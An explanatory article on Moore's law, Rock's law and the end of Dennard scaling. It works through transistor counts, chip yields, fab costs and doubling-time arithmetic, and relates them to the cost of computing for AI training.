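# Moore's law and Rock's law as guides to the pace of computing and the cost of hardware

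## Chips, chip factories and doubling times

Moore's law and Rock's law are rules of thumb about the chip industry. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, now usually given as every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, gave a doubling time of one year in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. It is named after Arthur Rock, an investor who sat on Intel's board.

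Moore's law and Rock's law are trends drawn from past data, and no law of physics guarantees the next doubling. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), a survey of technologies and their policy implications, treats Moore's law as a statement about how fast it is economical to exploit improvements in manufacturing. Expectations also helped sustain the trend. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, the engineer Carver Mead coined the name, and the industry's technologists then had to produce a breakthrough every year to keep up with it.

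### From wafer to package

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon with an electronic circuit built into its surface. The most important components are transistors, tiny switches that turn a current on or off. The rest are resistors, capacitors and diodes. Moore counted all these components, but later writers usually count only transistors.

NVIDIA says that Rubin, a chip for AI data centres it launched in 2026, has 336 billion transistors spread over two dies. A die is a rectangle of silicon cut from a larger disc.

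NVIDIA designs Rubin but does not manufacture it. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual design process. Engineers set out what the chip must do, turn that into a detailed model of its logic, and use software to convert the model into a drawing of the physical circuit. This takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, and the big design firms employ tens of thousands of people.

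The engineers design for one particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. Rubin belongs to the "3 nm" generation (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). The number used to be the size of a chip's smallest feature, which was 130 nm across on a 130 nm chip. More than a decade ago, according to Stanford University, packing circuits more tightly became much harder, and chipmakers turned to transistors that use the vertical dimension. Marketing departments kept lowering the number. No part of a 3 nm chip has to measure 3 nm, so transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon, is a better way to compare nodes.

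The drawing then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips. Dust can ruin chips, so the air in a fab's clean rooms holds a thousand times fewer particles than the air in a hospital operating theatre. Work starts with a wafer, a thin disc of extremely pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light onto it through a photomask, a kind of stencil that carries the designer's pattern. Developing the coating leaves gaps in it, and the fab etches away the material under those gaps. It repeats this with different patterns and materials until the transistors are complete, then builds up layers of metal wiring above them. The process takes hundreds of steps, but each step treats the entire wafer, so the fab makes trillions of transistors at once.

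HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives the area of each Rubin die as around 800 mm², about the largest that manufacturers can make. A 300 mm wafer has an area of roughly 70,700 mm², enough for 88 such dies if no space were wasted at the edge. A standard approximation accounts for that waste by subtracting the wafer's circumference divided by the square root of twice the die's area, which leaves about 65 dies. If Rubin's two dies share its transistors equally, each has 168 billion, or about 210 million per square millimetre, and the wafer holds some 11 trillion.

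Not all 65 dies will work, and the share that do is called the yield. As an illustration, if defects fall at random, averaging one per 1,000 mm², and a single defect ruins a die, the chance that an 800 mm² die has no defects is e^(−0.8), or about 45%. The wafer would then give 29 good dies, enough for 14 Rubins. A 100 mm² die would have a 90% chance of having no defects. Manufacturers guard the real figures closely, and designers make many imperfect dies usable by switching off the damaged part. The fab spends about the same on processing a wafer whether 29 of its dies work or 60, so the cost of each working die depends heavily on yield.

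After fabrication the wafer usually goes to a different plant, where machines cut it into dies, test them and seal the good ones in a package with connections to the outside. In AI chips the package can also connect several dies and memory. Rubin's package joins two dies through a fast link and adds up to 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which specialist memory firms make. "Chip" can therefore mean one die or a package containing several, so a transistor count "per chip" can double just because the package holds two dies instead of one.

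The stages can happen on different continents. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* announced that a fab in Arizona had produced the first American-made wafer of Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*, the silicon still had to go to Taiwan to be packaged with its memory.

The Arizona fab belongs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes chips under contract for other firms. NVIDIA, Apple, Qualcomm and Broadcom are all "fabless": they design chips and pay someone else to make them. Intel is one of the few companies that still does both. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).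 It makes nearly all of the world's AI chips.

The cost of fabs explains much of the split. An advanced fab costs more than $10 billion and takes several years to build, and its owner has to commit the money before knowing what demand will be. Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, relays an argument by Brian Albrecht, Geoffrey Manne, David Teece and Mario Zúñiga that a contract manufacturer copes with this better than a firm that makes only its own products. Its customers' busy periods fall at different times, so it can keep its machines running, and it spreads the cost of research over all its customers.

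### Doubling times and yearly growth

Both laws are stated as doubling times, while most economic figures are stated as annual growth rates. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 each year and multiplies by 2^(n/T) over n years.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Factor after ten years | Years to grow tenfold | Where the rate occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 | 3.3 | Moore's rate of 1965 |
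| 18 months | 59% | about 100 | 5.0 | a popular version of Moore's law |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 | 6.6 | Moore's law as usually stated now |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 | 13.3 | Rock's law |

Doubling every two years means growing by about 41% a year, not 50%. Because each year's growth applies to a larger base, growing by 50% a year gives a factor of 2.25 after two years and 58 after ten, while doubling every two years gives 32 after ten. From the same starting point, a quantity that doubles every 18 months is about three times as large after a decade as one that doubles every two years.

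The formula can also be rearranged to find a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor R in t years, its doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln R. Peddie reports in *First made-in-USA Blackwell rolls out* that Blackwell has 208 billion transistors. Blackwell came out in 2024, and Rubin followed two years later with 336 billion, so R is about 1.6 and the doubling time is about 2.9 years. Two chips from one company are a poor test of Moore's law, but the same calculation works on a longer record.

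Published growth rates can disagree in ways that are hard to see until they are put in the same form. IAPS cites a study in which the performance of AI chips doubles every 28 months, which is about 35% growth a year. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts growth in performance per chip at about 60% a year. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies performance by about 20 and the second by about 110. The most likely explanation is that the two figures are based on different measures of performance. Epoch AI's figure is for machine-learning work, in which chips have gained a lot of speed by calculating with less precise numbers.

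Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar, meaning a chip's speed divided by its purchase price, has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a rise of 32% a year. The price of a fixed amount of computing has therefore fallen by 24% a year rather than 32%, since 1/1.32 is 0.76.

### Splitting growth into factors

Many of the quantities that matter here are products of other quantities, whose yearly growth factors multiply. For instance, the number of transistors on a die is the die's area times its transistor density. If area grows by 5% a year and density by 35%, the transistor count grows by a factor of 1.05 × 1.35 ≈ 1.42, or 42% a year.

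Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm, in any base, divided by the logarithm of the total. With these numbers, density accounts for 86% of the growth and area for 14%.

Epoch AI compares two NVIDIA flagship chips, the P100 of 2016, which cost $5,700, and the H100 of 2022, which cost $34,000. The price rose sixfold and computing per dollar rose seventeenfold, so the H100 can do about 6 × 17, or 102, times as much computing as the P100. The logarithm of 6 is 39% of the logarithm of 102, so on a logarithmic scale about two fifths of the improvement came from buyers paying more per chip, and the rest came from more computing per dollar.

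Without logarithms, each factor's share would depend on which was counted first. Starting from one P100's worth of computing, the price rise adds 5 units and better value adds 96 if the price rise is counted first. If better value is counted first, it adds 16 units and the price rise adds 85. The logarithmic shares are the same in either order, but they do not establish what caused the increase. NVIDIA could charge six times as much partly because the H100 did so much more, so the two factors were not independent.

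Comparing these two chips also overstates the trend. At one doubling every 2.5 years, computing per dollar should have improved about fivefold in six years, but it improved seventeenfold from the P100 to the H100. Measuring growth between any two hand-picked chips carries this risk, so a line fitted through many chips is safer.

### Logarithmic charts and real prices

On an ordinary chart, a quantity that doubles steadily looks almost flat for decades and then rises sharply at the end. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic chart, on which each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same number, usually ten. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The line for Moore's law, at its two-year rate, rises one tenfold step every 6.6 years, and the line for Rock's law rises one every 13.3 years.

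A logarithmic chart makes large misses look small. Transistor counts since the early 1970s span about eight tenfold steps. On a chart covering that range, a chip with only half the transistors that the trend predicts sits below the line by about 4% of the chart's height, which is easy to overlook.

A nominal price is what buyers paid at the time, and a real price is that sum converted into the money of one chosen year to remove inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 22% between 2016 and 2022, so the P100's $5,700 comes to about $6,950 in 2022 money. In real terms, the flagship's price rose by a factor of 4.9 rather than six, and computing per dollar improved by a factor of about 21 rather than 17.

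Inflation is a growth factor, so the multiplication rule applies, and the nominal growth factor is the real growth factor times the inflation factor. In nominal dollars, Rock's law means a rise of 19% a year. With inflation at 3%, the real rise is 1.19/1.03, or about 15% a year, and the real doubling time is about 4.8 years instead of 4. Over forty years, the nominal cost of a fab would multiply by 1,024 and the real cost by about 310. Anyone who quotes a doubling time for a cost should therefore say whether it is in nominal or real dollars, which many people fail to do.

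### Why AI forecasters use the two laws

Training an AI model, which means calculating its internal numbers from data, takes a very large amount of computing. IAPS reports an estimate of 10,000 NVIDIA chips for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and a reported 25,000 newer, faster chips for GPT-4 in 2023. In January 2026, Epoch AI analysed company accounts and found that chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that break their costs down.

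The amount of computing a developer can buy is its budget times computing per dollar. At Epoch AI's rate of one doubling in computing per dollar every 2.5 years, a constant budget buys 16 times as much computing after a decade. Faster growth needs a bigger budget, and Epoch AI refers to projections of hundred-billion-dollar training runs by 2030. Moore's law is relevant to computing per dollar because a chip with more transistors can do more calculations at once, and Rock's law is relevant because chip buyers ultimately pay for the fabs. Neither law describes the price of a calculation, so a forecaster has to work out how the two combine to estimate it.

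## Moore's law: how many components a chip holds

In 1965, when Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, most integrated circuits went into expensive machines such as missiles, and many buyers doubted that the circuits would ever be cheap. Moore later recalled one of their arguments at an anniversary event (transcribed in Microprocessor Report, 2005). If only 20% of transistors come out working, a circuit of eight transistors should work with a probability of 0.2^8, or about once in 400,000 attempts. In his reply, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore reported that ordinary circuits already had yields comparable to those of single transistors, and he argued that putting more components on a chip was the way to make electronics cheap. His famous forecast supported that argument.

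### The cheapest number of components

Moore reasoned that a piece of silicon and its package cost about the same with ten components as with twenty, so adding components to a simple circuit lowers the cost of each. But each extra component can also fail, which reduces the yield. Beyond a certain number of components, the losses from falling yield outweigh the savings, and the cost per component rises again. At any time, then, there is a number of components that gives the lowest cost per component.

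Moore published no formula for his estimated cost curves, but a simple model gives curves of the same shape. Suppose every circuit costs the same to make and each component has an independent 2% chance of ruining it. A circuit with N components works with probability 0.98^N, so the cost per working component is proportional to 1/(N × 0.98^N). This cost is lowest at about 50 components. In a circuit of 10, each component costs more than twice as much, because so few share the fixed cost. In a circuit of 200, each costs about five times as much, because fewer than 2% of the circuits work.

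If manufacturing improves and the chance of failure drops to 1%, the circuit with the lowest cost per component has about 100 components, and each costs half as much as before. Better manufacturing therefore lowers the cost of a component and raises the most economical number to put on one chip.

Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest in circuits with about ten components in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected this number to reach 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975. By these estimates, a 1,000-component circuit in 1970 would cost twice as much to make as a 50-component circuit in 1965, with twenty times as many components.

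Moore also checked that such a chip was feasible. Fairchild could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows a quarter of a million per square inch. At that spacing, 65,000 components need about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were an inch or more across. He thought the heat would be manageable because a flat circuit has a cooling surface close to every component. He also thought raising yields would take engineering effort but no new science.

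### Sixteen doublings

Moore got the figure of 65,000 by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart. According to the Computer History Museum, he first drew the line in an internal Fairchild paper, through five points covering 1959 to 1964. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) explained that the line began at one component in 1959, when Fairchild introduced the first planar transistor. Doubling every year from there gives 2^6, or 64, components in 1965 and 2^16, or 65,536, in 1975. The most complex circuit he plotted for 1965 had 50 to 60 components.

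Moore thus forecast ten doublings from evidence of six. The forecast was also less precise than it looks, since the same line gives 2,048 components for 1970, about twice the figure he had read off his cost curves. Moore said later that he had not expected much precision. *Moore on Moore*, a history by The Chip Letter, recounts that Harry Knowles of Westinghouse made a bolder forecast in 1964, predicting 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer within ten years, and that Moore, who was in the audience, thought this ridiculous.

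Moore originally plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Later charts, including his own, plot the most complex chips on sale. In 1995 Moore justified the switch by arguing that costs rise so steeply past the cheapest size that nobody would sell a much larger circuit. The Chip Letter insists on the original meaning.

The two meanings have since diverged, because buyers of AI chips will pay a great deal for one very large die. At the defect rate in the earlier yield example, and if damaged dies can't be salvaged, a transistor on an 800 mm² die costs about twice as much before packaging as one on a 100 mm² die. A record transistor count is therefore a poor guide today to which chip is cheapest per transistor.

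### Why Moore slowed the rate in 1975

Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, returned to his forecast ten years later in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), where he split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into factors. The largest dies had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold. Together these made a 640-fold increase, but annual doubling over 16 years required an increase of about 65,000-fold. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which meant layouts that wasted less silicon on the gaps and insulating structures between components.

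On a logarithmic scale, cleverness accounts for 42% of the growth, finer lines for 31% and larger dies for 27%. Cleverness also had the least room left to improve. The densest chip of 1975 was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that stores data as packets of charge and passes them along a row, and it already had almost no space between its working areas. Moore expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four, and concluded that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

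The Computer History Museum attributes the slowdown to Moore's newer data including more microprocessors, which are less dense than memories. Moore's own paper instead attributes it to engineers running out of clever ways to increase density, and he gave the same explanation in 1995 and 2005.

Moore correctly predicted a slowdown, but it started sooner than he expected. He had given annual doubling a few more years because he knew that Intel had a CCD memory nearly ready for sale with four times the capacity of the 1975 chip, and that engineers were working on one four times larger again. Then the industry found that its memory chips sometimes lost data at random. Traces of radioactive material in the packaging gave off alpha particles, which knocked loose enough charge in the silicon to erase a stored bit. CCDs were especially sensitive, and the larger memories never went on sale. The rate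 of doubling slowed immediately. As Moore put it in 1995, "too much information" had led him away from what his own calculation implied.

The 1975 CCD had about 32,000 components by Moore's way of counting, half his forecast. He acknowledged at the 2005 event that he had predicted ten doublings and the industry had achieved nine. That is a good result for a forecast of a thousandfold rise, though the last point on his chart came from a type of memory the industry soon abandoned.

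Moore's 1975 figures also contained a better forecast than the one he announced. The two factors other than cleverness had produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, which is a doubling every 21 months. In 1995 Moore projected that rate forward from the 1975 chip and found that it fitted the following twenty years better than his two-year rate. A 64-megabit memory chip with at least 67 million transistors was then about to go on sale. Growing from 32,000 components in 1975 to 67 million takes 11 doublings in 20 years, or one every 22 months. In 2005 he put the actual rate since 1975 at about 21 months. Over thirty years, doubling every 21 months instead of every 24 gives more than four times as many components.

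These figures were for the most complex chips of any kind, which for most of the period were memories. Processors had far fewer transistors. An Intel Pentium of 1995 had nearly 5 million, so a forecast based on memories would have differed from one based on processors by a factor of 13 that year.

### Where the 18 months came from

Many people quote Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. Moore disowned that version in an interview for Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), saying "I never said 18 months". The 18-month figure came from Dave House, an Intel manager, who explained at the 2005 event he hosted that a doubling of transistors every two years was of little use for selling microprocessors. Intel therefore promoted a related claim in its marketing, that performance doubled about every 18 months, and people then applied that figure to transistors.

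House's claim was about performance, which depended on both the number of transistors on a chip and how fast each one switched. A count that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 1.68 in 18 months, so other improvements had to supply the remaining factor of 1.19, or about 12% a year. Much of that came from faster transistors, but the speed gains from shrinking them faded in the mid-2000s. The 18-month figure was never right for component counts over the long run. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) reviewed about forty years of Intel processors and found that the count doubled roughly every 24 months.

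### Counting from 1971 to 2026

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, went on sale in November 1971 with 2,300 transistors. NVIDIA launched its Rubin chip in January 2026 with 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). That is about 146 million times as many, or 27.1 doublings in 54.1 years, an average of one every 2.00 years. A forecaster in 1971 who applied a two-year doubling time to the 4004 would have predicted 324 billion transistors for January 2026.

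The agreement is partly luck, because the result depends on which product is chosen as the endpoint. NVIDIA also mounts two of the two-die Rubin packages and a general-purpose processor on one board, which it advertises as having six trillion transistors. PC Gamer pointed out that this total would take 30 dies of 200 billion transistors each, but the board has only four Rubin dies. Memory probably explains the difference, since the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin package come to 2.3 trillion transistors at one per bit. At the other extreme, MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 Pro, a phone chip made with TSMC's newest 2 nm generation, has more than 33 billion transistors, according to International Business Times' *MediaTek Beats Qualcomm to TSMC's 2nm Chip Race*.

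| Product of 2026 | Transistors | Average doubling time since the Intel 4004 |
|---|---|---|
| MediaTek phone processor | 33 billion | 2.3 years |
| One Rubin die | 168 billion | 2.07 years |
| One Rubin package (two dies) | 336 billion | 2.00 years |
| Rubin board, probably including memory | 6 trillion | 1.73 years |

Nearly all these averages are close to two years, even though the largest count is about 180 times the smallest. The final count has little effect on an average over 54 years. Counting a single die instead of the whole package halves the final count but lengthens the doubling time by less than a month. A long average therefore cannot show whether progress has slowed in the past decade.

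Over shorter periods, the doubling time depends more on whether transistors are counted per package or per die. Silicon Wire's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) gives 80 billion transistors for the single-die H100 of 2022, 208 billion for Blackwell and 336 billion for Rubin. From the H100 to Rubin, the count per package rose 4.2-fold in about four years, doubling every 1.9 years, while the count per die rose 2.1-fold, doubling every 3.7 years. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half the growth per package came from adding a second die.

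Fitting a line through many chips avoids relying on a chosen pair, but it can still leave unclear whether the pace has slowed in recent years. An automated analysis, The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), used the microprocessors in Wikipedia's list from 1970 to 2026 and found a doubling every 2.12 years (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 2.20). When it split the chips at the median year, the doubling time was 2.08 years in the earlier half and 2.44 in the later half. Over a decade, those rates give 28-fold and 17-fold growth, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

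That result doesn't rule out a slowdown, because the later chips scatter so widely around their line that a considerable change in rate could go undetected. According to the analysis, they may scatter because "microprocessor" no longer describes one kind of product. A Wikipedia list is also a poor sample, since it contains whatever its editors chose to add.

### Density, die size and node names

Moore's law has always depended on both larger dies and higher density. The 4004 measured about 12 mm², while a Rubin die measures around 800 mm². The larger area accounts for about six of the 26 doublings in components per die since 1971. Density accounts for the other 20, so density alone doubled every 2.7 years on average, which is slower than every two years.

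Dies can't grow much larger. The machine that prints patterns on a wafer exposes one rectangle at a time, and in ordinary production a die has to fit inside that rectangle, which is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². For decades, larger dies helped keep component counts on trend. The Chip Letter compares an Intel processor of 1975, at 20 mm², with Apple's M1 Max, at 425 mm². The H100 and the Rubin die are already near the limit, and the next generation of printing machines will lower it. Their new optics, known as High-NA, halve the area of each exposure, according to GSMinfo's *Нова ера процесорів наближається* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, plan larger photomasks to restore the lost area, with a pilot line in 2031 and equipment ready for industrial use in 2033.

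Node names exaggerate the growth in density. If "5 nm", "3 nm" and "2 nm" were real lengths, the density of a flat circuit would rise with the square of the ratio between them, by a factor of 2.8 from 5 nm to 3 nm and 2.25 from 3 nm to 2 nm. For a typical mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits, TSMC has quoted factors of only about 1.3 from its 5 nm generation to N3E, a version of its 3 nm process, and about 1.15 from N3E to 2 nm. Together these make a gain of about 1.5 times between 2020 and late 2025. At that pace, density would take more than nine years to double.

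Pitches, the distances between neighbouring structures, describe a node more accurately than its name does. The Chip Letter quotes an industry roadmap in which a 5 nm chip has 48 nm between transistor gates and 36 nm between the finest metal wires. The roadmap's chairman, Paolo Gargini, proposed replacing node names with those two distances and the number of transistor layers. Under his scheme, a chipmaker could still raise density by stacking transistors after the pitches stopped shrinking.

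Rubin's density rose faster than TSMC's averages suggest because different parts of a chip shrink at different rates. By TSMC's figures, logic circuits became about 1.6 times denser from 5 nm to N3E, while the memory cells that hold data on the same die hardly shrank. Rubin's gain over Blackwell was 62%, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, close to the figure for logic. Blackwell had gained 30% per die over the H100 within the same 5 nm family. Some of that gain must have come from design choices, so Moore's "cleverness" still contributed after 1975.

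The doubling time can thus be correctly calculated as nine years, using density across recent nodes, or as 1.9 years, using components per NVIDIA package.

### Dead or alive

According to The Chip Letter, in September 2022 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, called it "alive and well".

Huang was defending the high prices of new graphics cards. He meant that buyers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money every 18 months. That expectation adds price to House's version of the law and goes well beyond component counts. Huang also had an interest in the claim, since NVIDIA sells chip designs and software as the way to keep improving when manufacturing slows. The evidence on density partly supports him. A new node now brings a modest density gain for most kinds of circuit, and the largest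 dies cannot get any larger.

Gelsinger also had an interest, because Intel's plan to recover its position depended on new manufacturing processes. Intel counted transistors per package and aimed to raise the number from about 100 billion to a trillion in the eight years to 2030. That meant doubling it every 2.4 years, so even the optimists' target was slower than the two-year rate. His side can also cite the 1965 article, in which Moore wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems from smaller functions, "separately packaged and interconnected". Packages with several dies fit that description well.

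Adding a second identical die to a package doubles its transistor count, but it also doubles the silicon used. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", and a two-die package meets that condition only if each die becomes much cheaper to make. By component count alone, the largest AI packages are still roughly on schedule and single dies are well behind. Whether the law holds in Intel's sense depends on the cost of a transistor.

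NVIDIA has been inconsistent about whether to count dies or packages as processors. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*, Huang apologised on stage for having counted each two-die Blackwell package as one processor, and announced that a rack of 72 Rubin packages would have 144 in its name. By the rack's launch in January 2026, NVIDIA had gone back to calling it the NVL72. The same roadmap included Rubin Ultra, a package with four dies, for the second half of 2027. If each die had as many transistors as a current Rubin die, the package would have 672 billion. Doubling every two years from the Intel 4004 gives about 600 billion by then, so the package would be ahead of Moore's law without any increase in density.

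## Dennard scaling: why more transistors stopped meaning faster chips

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip with twice as many of them ran no hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. Dave House's claim that performance doubled every 18 months relied on these gains. Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s, while component counts kept rising.

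### Shrinking by a factor k

Nearly all modern chips use a type of transistor called a MOSFET. A voltage on its gate, an electrode separated from the silicon by a thin insulating layer, draws charge into a channel below and lets current flow. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink this device without changing its behaviour. They divided the voltages and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator, by a factor k. They also increased the concentration of the impurities that make the silicon conduct by the same factor. Because the electric field is voltage divided by distance, it stays the same, and charge moves through the channel at the same speed.

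The gate acts as a capacitor, with a capacitance proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by a factor of k, so the capacitance falls by k. Switching the transistor takes a charge equal to capacitance times voltage, so the charge falls by k². The current that delivers this charge falls by k, so the delay also falls by k. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by k². The transistor's area falls by k² too, so power per unit of area does not change.

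Dennard and his colleagues tested this with k = 5, shrinking the channel from 5 thousandths of a millimetre to 1 thousandth. The current curves of the two devices matched once the team reduced the scales for the smaller one fivefold, though they thought the match was so exact partly by luck.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report on the slowdown, gives 1.4 as the typical k for one manufacturing generation. The table shows the effects of one such step when the voltage also falls, and when it stays fixed but the clock still speeds up by a factor of 1.4.

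| Change after one step with k = 1.4 | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 1.96 | × 1.96 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.36 | × 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.51 | × 1 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 1.96 |
| Switches per second for the same power | × 2.7 | × 1.4 |

If the voltage stays fixed, the chip still gets twice as many transistors, but running them all at the higher speed doubles its power draw.

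Chipmakers never followed Dennard's rule exactly. They kept supply voltages at 5 V through the late 1980s and early 1990s, while features shrank from 2,000 nm to 500 nm. If voltage had fallen in proportion to feature size from 5 V at the 1,000 nm generation, it would have reached 0.9 V at 180 nm. Intel's first Pentium 4, a 180 nm processor of late 2000, ran at about 1.7 V. Because switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, each switch took about 3.6 times the energy that Dennard's rule would have allowed.

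### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, an energy barrier blocks most charge from crossing the channel. Heat gives the charge carriers a range of energies, though, and a few always have enough to get over the barrier, so a switched-off transistor leaks. That range depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Dennard and his colleagues found in 1974 that this behaviour did not scale, and they worried about it mainly for memory chips, which must hold their charge.

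According to the National Research Council, leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that the threshold voltage is lowered. Thresholds were once about 800 millivolts, and cutting one to 400 multiplies the leakage by 10,000. Leakage started out so small that for years such increases did not matter. By the 90 nm generation, in the mid-2000s, it had become a noticeable part of a chip's power, and designers could no longer lower the threshold much.

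That also kept the supply voltage up, because a transistor's speed depends roughly on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. Newer transistor shapes have greatly reduced leakage, but current chips still run at roughly 0.7 V, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Dennard's rule would have brought the voltage well below 0.1 V by the 5 nm generation if node names were real lengths.

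Refrigerating a chip would reduce leakage, but for most computers the cost outweighs the benefit. Air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a processor, and by the early 2000s designers were approaching that limit. They had made matters worse by raising clock speeds faster than transistors were improving. In the late 1980s, one clock tick lasted 60 to 90 basic switching delays. By 2003–2004 designers had cut this to 12 to 25, so the chip did less work per tick and switched more often.

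### Many cores and specialised chips

Gelsinger (2001), then an Intel executive, wrote in the conference paper *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* that clock speed had risen 50-fold over the previous decade. He attributed a factor of 13 to manufacturing and a factor of 4 to design. A 50-fold rise in a decade is a doubling every 21 months. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz (3.8 billion ticks a second) in November 2004. Its Core i9-14900KS, a desktop processor released in 2024, reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, which works out to a doubling time of about 27 years.

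Performance on a single stream of instructions had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years, a factor of over 650. Growth then slowed sharply but did not stop, because designers could still make a processor do more per clock cycle. Doing so takes disproportionately more chip area and power. Fred Pollack of Intel observed that doubling a processor's area multiplies its performance by only about 1.4. The National Research Council compares two Intel designs, the i486 and the Pentium 4, as if both used the same manufacturing technology. The Pentium 4 is about 6 times as fast but draws 23 times the power, so each instruction takes about 4 times the energy.

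Pollack's rule also explains the move to multiple cores, which are separate processors on one chip. Doubling a core's area raises its performance only 1.4-fold, but two copies of the original core can do twice the work if the software splits its work between them. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program must run in sequence, 16 cores speed it up only 6.4 times, and no number of cores can speed it up more than tenfold.

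Simpler cores use less energy per instruction, but the National Research Council expected that saving to be limited to a factor of about ten. Specialised chips save more because they do one kind of work and avoid much of the energy used to fetch instructions and move data. Among chips made with similar 180–250 nm technology, those built for one application were about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors. Designing one cost $20–50 million at the time, so only products with large sales justified it.

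AI has become a market for chips that do many calculations at once. NVIDIA's H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, slower than the 2 GHz Pentium 4 that Intel launched in August 2001. At its rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, it completes about 540,000 operations per clock cycle.

### The 10 GHz processor

In December 2000, Intel forecast that within five to ten years a processor would have more than 400 million transistors and run at 10 GHz on less than one volt. Bekker (2000) reported the forecast in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, and the company's press release is preserved in Miller's mailing-list post *Intels 30 nanometer(s) transistor* (2000). At the time, the Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz. To reach 10 GHz in ten years, clock speed had to double only every 3.7 years, about half the pace of the 1990s, so the forecast must have looked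 cautious.

Bolder predictions followed. In February 2001, Gelsinger predicted a billion transistors and 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. In June, Intel (2001) announced that it would build billion-transistor processors approaching 20 GHz in about 2007. In August, Paul Otellini, an Intel executive, expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10 GHz (Grevstad, 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*). In 2002, Gelsinger, by then chief technology officer, told a trade show that the typical desktop computer of 2010 would run at 30 GHz (Route Fifty, 2002, *Intel exec*).

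Intel announced in January 2007 that its coming 45 nm processors would have over 400 million transistors with two cores and over 800 million with four. The first, running at 3 GHz, went on sale that November. In March 2010 Intel released the Core i7-980X, a six-core processor with 1.17 billion transistors and a clock speed of 3.33 GHz. Gelsinger's transistor forecast was therefore slightly low, and his clock forecast was six to nine times too high.

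Intel's engineers knew about the power problem. Gelsinger's paper projected impossibly high power consumption if trends continued, and recommended multiple cores and specialised circuits, which the industry later adopted. Switching power is proportional to the number of transistors, the capacitance of each, the square of the voltage and the clock speed, so the power of the billion-transistor chip planned for 2007 can be roughly estimated from that of the Pentium 4. The new chip would have had 24 times the transistors, a quarter of the capacitance each (45 nm instead of 180 nm), about a third of the squared voltage at one volt, and 13 times the clock speed, which multiply to 27 times the power. The 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 drew about 55 watts, so the new chip would have drawn about 1,500. A chip made mostly of on-board memory, which uses about a tenth of the power of logic, would have needed much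 less, but probably still more than air cooling could remove.

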